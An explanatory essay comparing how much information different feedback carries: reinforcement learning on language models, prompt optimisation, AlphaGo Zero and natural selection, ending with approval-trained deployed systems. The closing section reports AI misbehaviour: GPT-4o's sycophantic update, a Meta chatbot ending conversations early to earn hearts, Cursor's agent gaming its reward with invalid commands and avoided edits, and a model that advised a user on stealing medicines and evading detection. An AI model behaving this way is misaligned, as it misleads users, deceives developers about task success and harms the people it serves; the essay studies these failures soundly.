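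A related method, OPSD, gives the teacher a worked solution to the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reports that OPSD makes one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO runs in the comparison made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. But at an equal budget, each OPSD update takes 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the solution given to the teacher mattered by replacing it with another problem's solution or leaving it out. Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics competitions rose from 63.1 per cent to 65.0 with the right solution, 65.1 with another problem's solution and 65.3 with none. The student's improvement therefore didn't depend on the solution, even though it gave the teacher far more information than any verdict could carry.

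### Written criticism

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a method that keeps the verdicts and adds criticism of failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads each wrong attempt alongside a correct derivation and quotes the sentence where the reasoning fails. The criticism affects training only on that sentence and the 50 tokens after it. Accuracy on problems unlike the training set was 5.5 points higher than with GRPO alone. A teacher with the correct derivation in its prompt added 5.8 points, and combining that teacher with the criticism added another 3.9.

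The student could also write the criticism itself. It quoted its own sentences accurately less often than GPT-5 mini did (82 per cent of the time, compared with 96), but adding its criticism to the teacher with the derivation still produced about two thirds of the gain. The criticism therefore doesn't have to come from an outside model, though someone still has to supply the derivations. An outside critic can write a lot of text. *MulFeRL* (2026) allows GPT-4o up to 1,024 tokens of feedback on a response, which could come to about 25 million tokens over 24,000 attempts.

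*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback to improve a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. It runs the system on a few training examples. A language model then rewrites the prompt based on the transcripts, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or a list of unmet requirements. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and may use it as the starting point for later rewrites.

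One task was to answer questions that require two searches. The original prompt was one sentence asking for a query. The final prompt explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish and the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region. The model rewriting the prompt could produce this rule from a few failures because it had already learned a great deal about parishes, regions and searching.

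With Qwen3-8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA did better on five of the six tasks; the exception was the AIME competition, where GRPO scored 38 per cent and GEPA 32. GEPA used most of its attempts to check prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts. These counts exclude calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

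The headline figure of "up to 35 times fewer" attempts compares GEPA with a GRPO run that failed. It comes from an instruction-following test, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO scored lower after training than before.

GEPA edits a prompt while GRPO adjusts weights, so they differ in more than their feedback. GEPA's search procedure also matters. It keeps any prompt that gets the best score on at least one example. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always build on the prompt with the best average score instead, using the same kind of written feedback, its gain over the original prompts across four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. About half of the gain therefore depended on how GEPA searched.

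### Millidge's argument about relevant bits

Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) argues that what the bits are about matters more than how many there are. Its starting point is that reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and can produce strong gains in ten. Ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing, although by Ord's and Patel's estimates they supply vastly more information than ten steps of reinforcement learning.

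Millidge attributes this to the signal-to-noise ratio. Pretraining text contains information about how to succeed at the task, but that information is a small part of what the network has to predict, whereas a verdict is only about success.

He compares this to suddenly lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. The random changes to the weights shrink, and the model improves quickly because it can learn finer distinctions that the noise had hidden. Pretraining spreads this improvement thinly over everything the model does, while reinforcement learning concentrates it in one kind of task, which improves sharply as the others stay the same or get slightly worse. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to work only when the target is a few bits from what the model already does.

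The learning he describes seems fast partly because he counts steps instead of verdicts. The experiments with one training problem use 1,024 attempts per step, so ten steps use more than 10,000 verdicts.

In the memorisation study, identifying the target among 500 numbers required only 9 bits of information, yet it took 599 attempts. Millidge allows for such cases by requiring that pretraining first bring the model to a reasonable pass rate.

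The experiments with richer feedback mostly suggest that its relevance to the target behaviour matters. In Gernitis's project, one verdict per attempt on whether the answer was correct worked better than a reward on every token for resembling a teacher model's output. SDPO's detailed feedback helped with the problems it was about but not with others.

### Retraining on successful attempts

Millidge's main evidence compares two ways of training on the same text. A trainer can use a policy gradient, or can collect a model's successful attempts and use them for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learns from every token. Millidge says that fine-tuning does worse in practice, although a count of bits per token would predict that it does far better. Millidge attributes this to the signal about success being lost among all the other tokens.

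The published results are mixed. Copying successes worked less well than GRPO in the string-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, which supports him. Hübotter and colleagues got 42.7 per cent from fine-tuning on successes and 41.2 per cent from GRPO, but those successes came from the model with feedback in its prompt, and producing them took twice as many generations as SDPO used. Adding the model's unaided successes made the result worse. Both scores were measured on problems the model had trained on.

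Neither comparison shows whether the policy gradient's advantage comes from using the rejected attempts or from having less noise. In theory, these explanations are equivalent for small updates on fresh attempts. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let s be the change to the weights that would make an attempt more likely. The policy gradient is the average of R × s over all attempts. Fine-tuning on successes uses the average of s over the successful attempts, which equals the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. For any one problem, the two updates therefore point in the same direction on average. Adhinarta and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers distillation from an ideal teacher.

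Rejected attempts contribute to the update when a method such as GRPO subtracts the average reward. This reduces the noise without changing the expected direction, because the average of s over all the policy's own attempts is zero. For features of the text that have nothing to do with success, such as a habit of starting sentences with "So", the variance of the update falls from being proportional to the pass rate p to being proportional to p(1 − p). Using the rejections therefore removes a tenth of this noise at a pass rate of 10 per cent and nine tenths at 90 per cent.

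A single attempt also affects incidental features, and these effects cancel only over many attempts, so Millidge's claim that a policy gradient pushes only towards success is true only on average. His explanation applies better to text by other writers, whose habits differ consistently from the model's, so the effects don't cancel.

Noise can make a model worse even when training uses no verdicts. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, which should have left it unchanged on average. At every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions. The company attributes this to small chance differences between each batch and the model's usual output. It says that training on those differences changes the model, so the samples no longer match what it would write.

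Low noise in the updates isn't enough to ensure improvement either. Adhinarta and colleagues measured how much each method's updates varied between runs, with zero meaning no noise. Self-distillation scored at most 0.05, and GRPO scored between 1.97 and 4.11. They then compared each update with a reference direction, the one that would raise the reward on new problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). On programming with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates were consistent but pointed slightly the wrong way, which averaging over more attempts would not correct. The measurement covers only the start of training and doesn't always predict the outcome. Some OPSD runs improved accuracy considerably even though their updates pointed away from the reference direction.

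A trainer could find out what rejections contribute by running the same policy gradient method twice on fresh attempts, once with the average reward subtracted and once without. If the calculation above is right, the two runs should differ little on problems the model rarely solves and a great deal on problems it nearly always solves.

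## Selection without a trained starting point in board games and in natural selection

The language models in these experiments had all been pretrained, so they may already have had any skill that selection seemed to teach them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, had no such starting point. It began with random weights and random moves, and became stronger than any human player with only the result of each game as outside feedback. Life also began without eyes or brains, and natural selection produced both through differences in survival and reproduction.

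### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes the board and its recent history as input. It outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, including passing, and a forecast of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

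Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's own probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search begins with moves to which the network gives high probability and gradually shifts to those with high average evaluations.

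The numbers of visits give a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p. The program plays against itself using π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 or −1, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first part improves the forecast of the winner, the middle part moves p towards π, and the last part penalises large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that it captures a group of stones and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target for that move is then about 75 per cent. Next time, the network is more likely to give a high probability to such a move before any search, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

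At the start of training, the network's forecasts are worthless, but every game still ends with a correct result. The forecasts can become accurate first for positions near the end, where little can change. The search can then use those forecasts to choose better moves slightly earlier, and the improvement spreads back towards the opening.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it understood the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and at 70 hours it was playing games with several simultaneous battles. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things people learn.

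### Game results, network size and strength

Silver and colleagues trained two versions. The parameter counts below are approximate and come from adding up the layers of each network.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Most that the results could carry, in bits | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Parameters in the network | 23 million | 46 million |
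| Bits from results per parameter | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Match result | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles, and AlphaGo Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. The results of the longer run carry at most 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes. At the earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, the larger network could store 92 million bits, about three times as much.

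Much of the playing strength comes from search during play. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of the time, the larger version reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, always playing its highest-probability move, reached 3,055. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the full program would win about 200,000 games against its own network for every game it lost. The network alone still came close to the 3,144 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion.

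Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict moves in human games. This network predicted professional moves better and was a stronger player at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it benefited from human knowledge about learning systems. Silver and colleagues compared network designs by training each on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and using a single network for both the move probabilities and the forecast of the winner added about 600 more. The count of bits from game results doesn't include what the designers knew when they made those choices.

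*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero's to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without further knowledge of any of them. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong at these games. At Go, it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the board.

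### Where the structure comes from

The rules of Go are an exact simulator. They give the position that follows any legal move with almost no computation, so the program can find out what a move leads to without playing it. The count of 4.9 million bits covers only the results of finished games. It excludes everything the program obtains by applying the rules during its searches, such as which moves are legal and which stones a move captures.

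AlphaGo Zero's search uses this access to the rules to produce a training target for every move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the shorter run contained nearly a billion moves, each with a target of 362 probabilities, and the program ran about 320,000 simulations for every game result. Because the search recommends moves for each position separately, a good move in a lost game can still become more likely, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

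This detailed feedback reduced the number of games but not the need for computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that the previous version played 30 million over several months. Although the article quotes David Silver as saying that algorithms matter much more than big data and massive computation, 4.9 million games of 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, would take about 12 years to play one after another. DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once to finish in three days. The article mentions four processors, but AlphaGo Zero used those in its matches, not in training.

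Self-play also keeps the outcome of each game uncertain, so each result can be informative. Against a fixed opponent rated 2,000 points higher, a player would win about one game in 100,000. Over 4.9 million such games, the player would win only about 49, and all the results together would carry less than 1,000 bits.

An uncertain result doesn't necessarily help a player improve. Two players who move at random each win about half their games, but the result of such a game gives very little information about any single move. As the program gets better, both sides make fewer blunders, and finer differences in play decide who wins.

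### What computation adds to the information

Anyone who had the rules of Go, AlphaZero's training program and the random numbers it used could reproduce the final network exactly, given enough computing time. By the data-processing inequality, the network therefore contains no information that wasn't in those inputs, which are short apart from the random numbers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) argues that it is clearly wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned little or nothing. It says the standard theories of information seem to imply that conclusion because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

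Computation can make simple things unpredictable to an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long sequence of digits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key, but cryptographers believe nobody with a realistic amount of time can tell the output of a good generator from real randomness.

Computation can also produce patterns that are worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid and collide with other shapes, although gliders aren't part of the rules. An observer who doesn't have time to calculate every cell does better to learn how gliders behave.

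Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity to measure this learnable structure. A body of data can be recorded as a program that predicts it within a given time limit, plus extra bits for whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program may predict better and so need fewer extra bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that makes the total smallest. The extra bits that program needs are the part of the data that looks random to an observer with that time limit.

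For records of games between strong Go players, the definition gives very different results depending on how much time the observer has to compute. With unlimited time, the best program could be short, because it could retrain the players from scratch whenever it needed a prediction. With one second per move, it would have to already contain a lot of knowledge about Go, much as AlphaGo Zero's network does.

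Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss, which is the average number of bits a network needs to record each new token as it trains. Suppose a network reads a million tokens once, and its loss falls from 5 bits to 3, with an average of 3.5. Recording the tokens during training takes 3.5 million bits. If the network had started out fully trained, it would have needed 3 million. The difference of 500,000 bits roughly measures how much the network had to learn. A stricter method adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between a teacher network and a student.

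The paper's description of this as creating information is open to dispute. The Shannon information doesn't increase, and a defender of the classical theory could reply that computation only derives what the rules already implied. Either way, the limit of one bit per verdict applies only to what the learner can't work out for itself.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Epiplexity depends on the observer, so Go has no single epiplexity value. The estimate from the loss can also be too high, because a badly tuned network that learns the same thing more slowly gets a higher figure. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. The definition also assumes a fixed body of data, whereas AlphaGo Zero generated its own data, which changed as it improved.

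### Why a generation seems to be worth one bit

In natural selection, the environment provides the feedback, which is the number of offspring each organism leaves. If each pair of parents has four children and the population stays the same size, half the children must die or fail to reproduce. If survival depended entirely on genes, the types that survive would be twice as common among the next generation's parents as they were among the children. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the parents' distribution from the children's would be log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

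When half the population survives, the divergence between the distribution of genes before and after selection is at most one bit. If luck alone decides who survives, the divergence is zero. If half the children carry a gene that gives them a 60 per cent chance of survival, and the others have a 40 per cent chance, the divergence is only 0.029 bits.

With N children per pair, the same calculation gives log₂(N/2) bits. Worden first published this formula in 1995, and in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) he defends it as an upper limit on how fast selection can add useful design to a species over the long term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of parents with 16 children, two of whom survive, which comes to 3 bits per generation.

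### Haldane's cost and Kimura's estimate

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reached a similar limit in 1957 by counting deaths. Suppose each organism carries one copy of a gene, and a new variant of that gene has a small advantage. While the variant spreads, some organisms die because they lack it. These deaths total about ln(1/p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the variant's starting frequency. The total does not depend on the size of the advantage, because a variant with a smaller advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations to spread.

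For a variant that starts in one organism out of 1,024 to spread through the population, selection must therefore cause deaths totalling 6.93 times the population size. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical total. If a species can survive losing a tenth of its population to this selection in each generation, replacing one gene takes about 300 generations.

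Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted Haldane's cost of selection into bits. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* counts him among the first to treat selection as a way of gaining information about the environment. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. Without selection, a variant with a starting frequency of 1/1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over the population, so its takeover under selection represents 10 bits. This is the selection distance in the opening case, and Haldane's 6.93 is the same distance in natural logarithms. Selection therefore accumulates 1/ln 2, or 1.44, bits for each loss equal to one whole population.

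Kimura put the cost at 0.199 populations per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period would provide about 140 million bits, and Kimura put the total on the order of 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes). The estimate depends heavily on the cost and the number of generations. The 0.199 figure comes from a hypothesis that mutation rates and similar quantities settle where the total genetic burden is smallest. If there were only 100 million generations, as Worden estimates, the total would be 29 million bits.

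### MacKay's comparison of sexual and asexual populations

In 1999 David MacKay, a physicist who worked on information theory, described a simple model in which sexual reproduction greatly exceeds these rates. Each genome has G positions, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles, and only the fitter half survives to reproduce. The population gains up to about one good position per generation without sex, and on the order of √G with it.

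The √G comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If the positions start at random, fitness has a mean of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection raises average fitness by about 0.4√G, or 40 for a genome of 10,000 positions.

Sexual reproduction maintains variation in fitness. Two parents usually have different good positions in their genomes, and shuffling them produces some children with more good positions than either parent. In an asexual population, the descendants of a few fit individuals soon take over. They are nearly identical, so selection can act only on new mutations.

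A gain of 40 good positions is compatible with survival providing at most one bit, because the two figures measure different things. The good variant at each position becomes only slightly more common, going from 50 per cent of the population to 50.4. Over all 10,000 positions, that shift amounts to a divergence of about 0.46 bits. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, however, so if the good variants kept spreading at this rate for ten generations, they would reach 54 per cent and the divergence would be about 46 bits, well over one bit per generation.

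Each organism survives or dies separately, but the limit of one bit per generation counts only one outcome for the whole generation. There are close to 2²ᴺ ways to choose N survivors from 2N children, so the pattern of survival can carry nearly 2N bits. Sexual reproduction can combine useful variants from many survivors in the same descendant.

Worden objects that MacKay's additive fitness is unrealistic, because proteins work only if their parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme is missing. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many factors, not a sum.

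MacKay's model assumes that fitness is additive, which is less of a problem when variants multiply fitness than when parts are useless on their own. If every good variant multiplies fitness by the same amount, organisms rank in the same order as in MacKay's model, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But if an improvement is worth nothing until forty parts are in place, shuffling genomes gives selection no gradual path to follow. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found a large benefit from recombination in a model of bacteria that exchange genes with their surroundings, but they also assumed additive fitness.

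In Worden's own example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design, which evolve in ten stages of 4 bits. Each stage gives a 2 per cent advantage and takes about 130 generations to spread. The organ therefore takes 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and he sees no way for sex to speed up the spread. But his calculation applies only if each stage has to wait for the previous one. If each of the ten improvements is useful without the others, all ten can spread through a sexual population at the same time, in about 130 generations.

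### The modern bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by comparing evolution with selection to the same process without it. Evolution is partly random, so each version gives a probability distribution over possible populations. The information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. They prove that it can't grow in one generation by more than

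k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures the variation in fitness and is 1 bit in the simple case where half the population survives and genes determine which half.

Earlier limits were stricter by a factor of about N, the population size, because they assumed that selection makes the outcome certain. Suppose a new variant appears in one organism in a population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. To make its success certain in a single generation, selection would have to stop every other organism from reproducing. This requires 6.64 bits of variation in fitness and gains the same amount of information. If selection only raises the chance slightly, each bit of variation in fitness can yield up to 100 bits of information. Strong selection is wasteful because it also makes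 the variant spread unusually fast, which adds nothing to the final result.

Weak selection maintains very little information at each gene, but a genome can have many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely shuffled genes, where each good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits at each gene, meaning the good variant was present about two thirds of the time. Together the genes held 88 bits of information about the organism's overall quality, and maintaining it required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. With the same 0.0012 bits, strong selection would have maintained only about a fiftieth as much information.

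This also weakens a limit on how much information a genome can retain. Yudkowsky had argued that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. If copying errors change each DNA letter about once in 100 million generations, and selection can remove about one harmful error per generation, then selection can preserve about 100 million letters at 2 bits each. Hledík and colleagues describe earlier limits of the same form and report that later work found ways to exceed them, notably when organisms shuffle their genes. The older limits remain roughly right without shuffling.

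For humans, the new bound would allow about 600 bits per generation, assuming an effective population of 10,000 and a modest variation in fitness of 0.03 bits. A million generations could supply 600 million bits, or a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. Natural selection may therefore have added information much more slowly than the bound allows, but the number of offspring doesn't by itself limit it to about one bit per generation.

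### Information in the genome and complexity in the organism

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it could hold up to 6 billion bits. Much of this capacity may hold little or no information in the sense used by Hledík and colleagues, because many different sequences would serve the same function. Selection detectably affects less than 15 per cent of the genome, although the rest could still contain considerable information spread thinly over many positions.

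Worden measures the information that selection has fixed in the organism itself. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while all of another has blue eyes, the second has one more bit of this information. Hledík and colleagues prove that selection can't specify more about organisms than it specifies about their genomes. But an organism can have far more parts than its genome has bits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 14 for each bit of the genome's capacity. Genes specify processes of growth, and those processes, the laws of physics and the individual's experience produce most of the detail, much as a few short rules produce intricate patterns in the Game of Life.

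A commenter on *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* accuses Yudkowsky of confusing two senses of information. Yudkowsky defines a bit as eliminating half the possibilities, then uses the number of bits to limit how much DNA can be meaningful. The objection is fair, because a long stretch of DNA could matter to the organism even if selection left it only slightly different from what chance would have produced.

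Evolution can also bring out old abilities, as training does with a pretrained model. Worden imagines a mole species in which one gene has switched off eye growth but the instructions for making eyes remain. If its descendants moved above ground, they could recover a complete eye within a few generations, far faster than his speed limit allows for evolving new designs.

Worden thinks human intelligence largely reuses older abilities. At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added about 10 million bits of brain design over 100 million generations. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about 2 million years, or roughly 100,000 generations, so even a full bit per generation would have added just 1 per cent to that total. He concludes that language must rely mostly on abilities that other primates already had. He may be right, but his arithmetic depends on his speed limit,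 and the newer bound would allow far more change in the same time.

### What the two cases share

Both processes depend on enormous numbers of trials. The shorter AlphaGo Zero run used about 1.6 trillion simulations, and a lineage with a constant population of 10,000 would include a trillion lives over 100 million generations. Variation is easy to produce in both, since the program can try another move in a fraction of a second and every birth produces a slightly different genome. Both also take place in structured environments where partial success counts. A Go player who learns to save one group of stones wins slightly more often, and an animal that can only tell light from dark may still escape a predator. Neither process could find a 256-bit password, because a nearly correct guess is rejected like any other wrong guess.

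AlphaGo Zero and natural selection differ in how they use feedback. AlphaGo Zero's search examines alternatives at every move, and gradients then adjust millions of weights in directions that should improve play. Mutations occur whether or not they will help, and an organism's death doesn't show which gene was at fault. Natural selection has to separate useful genes from their neighbours by shuffling them over many generations, and even with optimal shuffling it can't do better than the lower bounds for evolutionary search.

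Board games and natural selection also differ in how much the learner could work out without selection feedback. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero lacked only the computing power to find it, whereas an insect's genes don't determine which poison a plant will produce next. Some of the information a species acquires therefore has to come from the environment, through the deaths of insects that eat the plant.

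## What approval feedback has done in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have also published results from training products on user reactions.

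### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rewards replies for several things, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The updated model praised people too much, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

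OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main reward has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid reply comes out 0.7 points ahead. At 60 per cent, the flattering reply is 0.2 points ahead. (These figures are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

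OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy.

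OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later one says only that each change may have played a part and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither reports repeating the training without the thumbs reward, which is the obvious test. OpenAI also hasn't said how many ratings it used or how sycophantic the model was before the update, so outsiders can't work out how much the model changed for a given amount of feedback.

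People reward flattery less consistently than the episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between responses. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent. The rest were ties. The difference was 10.6 points in a dataset judged by crowdworkers and 1.5 points in one that sampled people across five countries. Agreement was also often appropriate because the user was right.

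A weak preference can have a large effect if the distance penalty in training is small. Suppose agreeable replies earn 0.086 more reward on average, the difference in Chatbot Arena, and no other reward offsets this difference. By the earlier formula, a penalty of 0.1 per bit would multiply the odds of an agreeable reply by 1.8, and a penalty of 0.01 per bit would multiply them by nearly 400.

Memory is another possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

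### Hearts, code suggestions and edits

Meta has published more of its numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so each message provides very little information on average. The researchers therefore increased the share of hearts in their training data to a tenth, or 100,000 out of a million examples. At the one-in-1,000 rate, those hearts came from about 100 million messages. The labels in the final dataset could carry at most 469,000 bits, which is more than 300 times the upper limit for the backflip.

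The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
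| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often used a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye too early. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish, and the model that put the most weight on hearts said goodbye every time.

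A 28 per cent increase means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. If the live replies followed the rates in the table, those million messages would also have included about 21,000 extra goodbyes, or roughly 75 for each extra heart. The reward model had little chance to learn that most of these goodbyes were unwelcome, because its training data had only two labels, and an irritating goodbye got the same "no heart" label as a useful answer that nobody reacted to. Han and colleagues also found the reward model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

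Meta relied less on user reactions for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and used the choices of trained annotators as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. Seven of the eight models released this way increased engagement, which was the stated aim, but this doesn't show whether the conversations were good for people.

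Approval worked much as intended in Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests the next change to a programmer's code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

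The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. Acceptance is a good feedback signal for this task because the programmer can see the whole suggestion and usually wants what the developer wants them to have.

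A reward of zero for doing nothing caused trouble in Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which performs longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command. This had the same effect as a reward of zero, which was better than the negative reward for failing, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

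Cursor corrected this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was editing less. In a live comparison, training on user responses made the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent. Cursor doesn't say how many responses it used.

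### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. The model had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations.

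In most runs, a batch of 160 conversations produced ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. Choosing which conversations go into each group conveys at most about 101 bits. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The trained model encouraged gambling, drug use and violence. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever, and advised her on avoiding detection.
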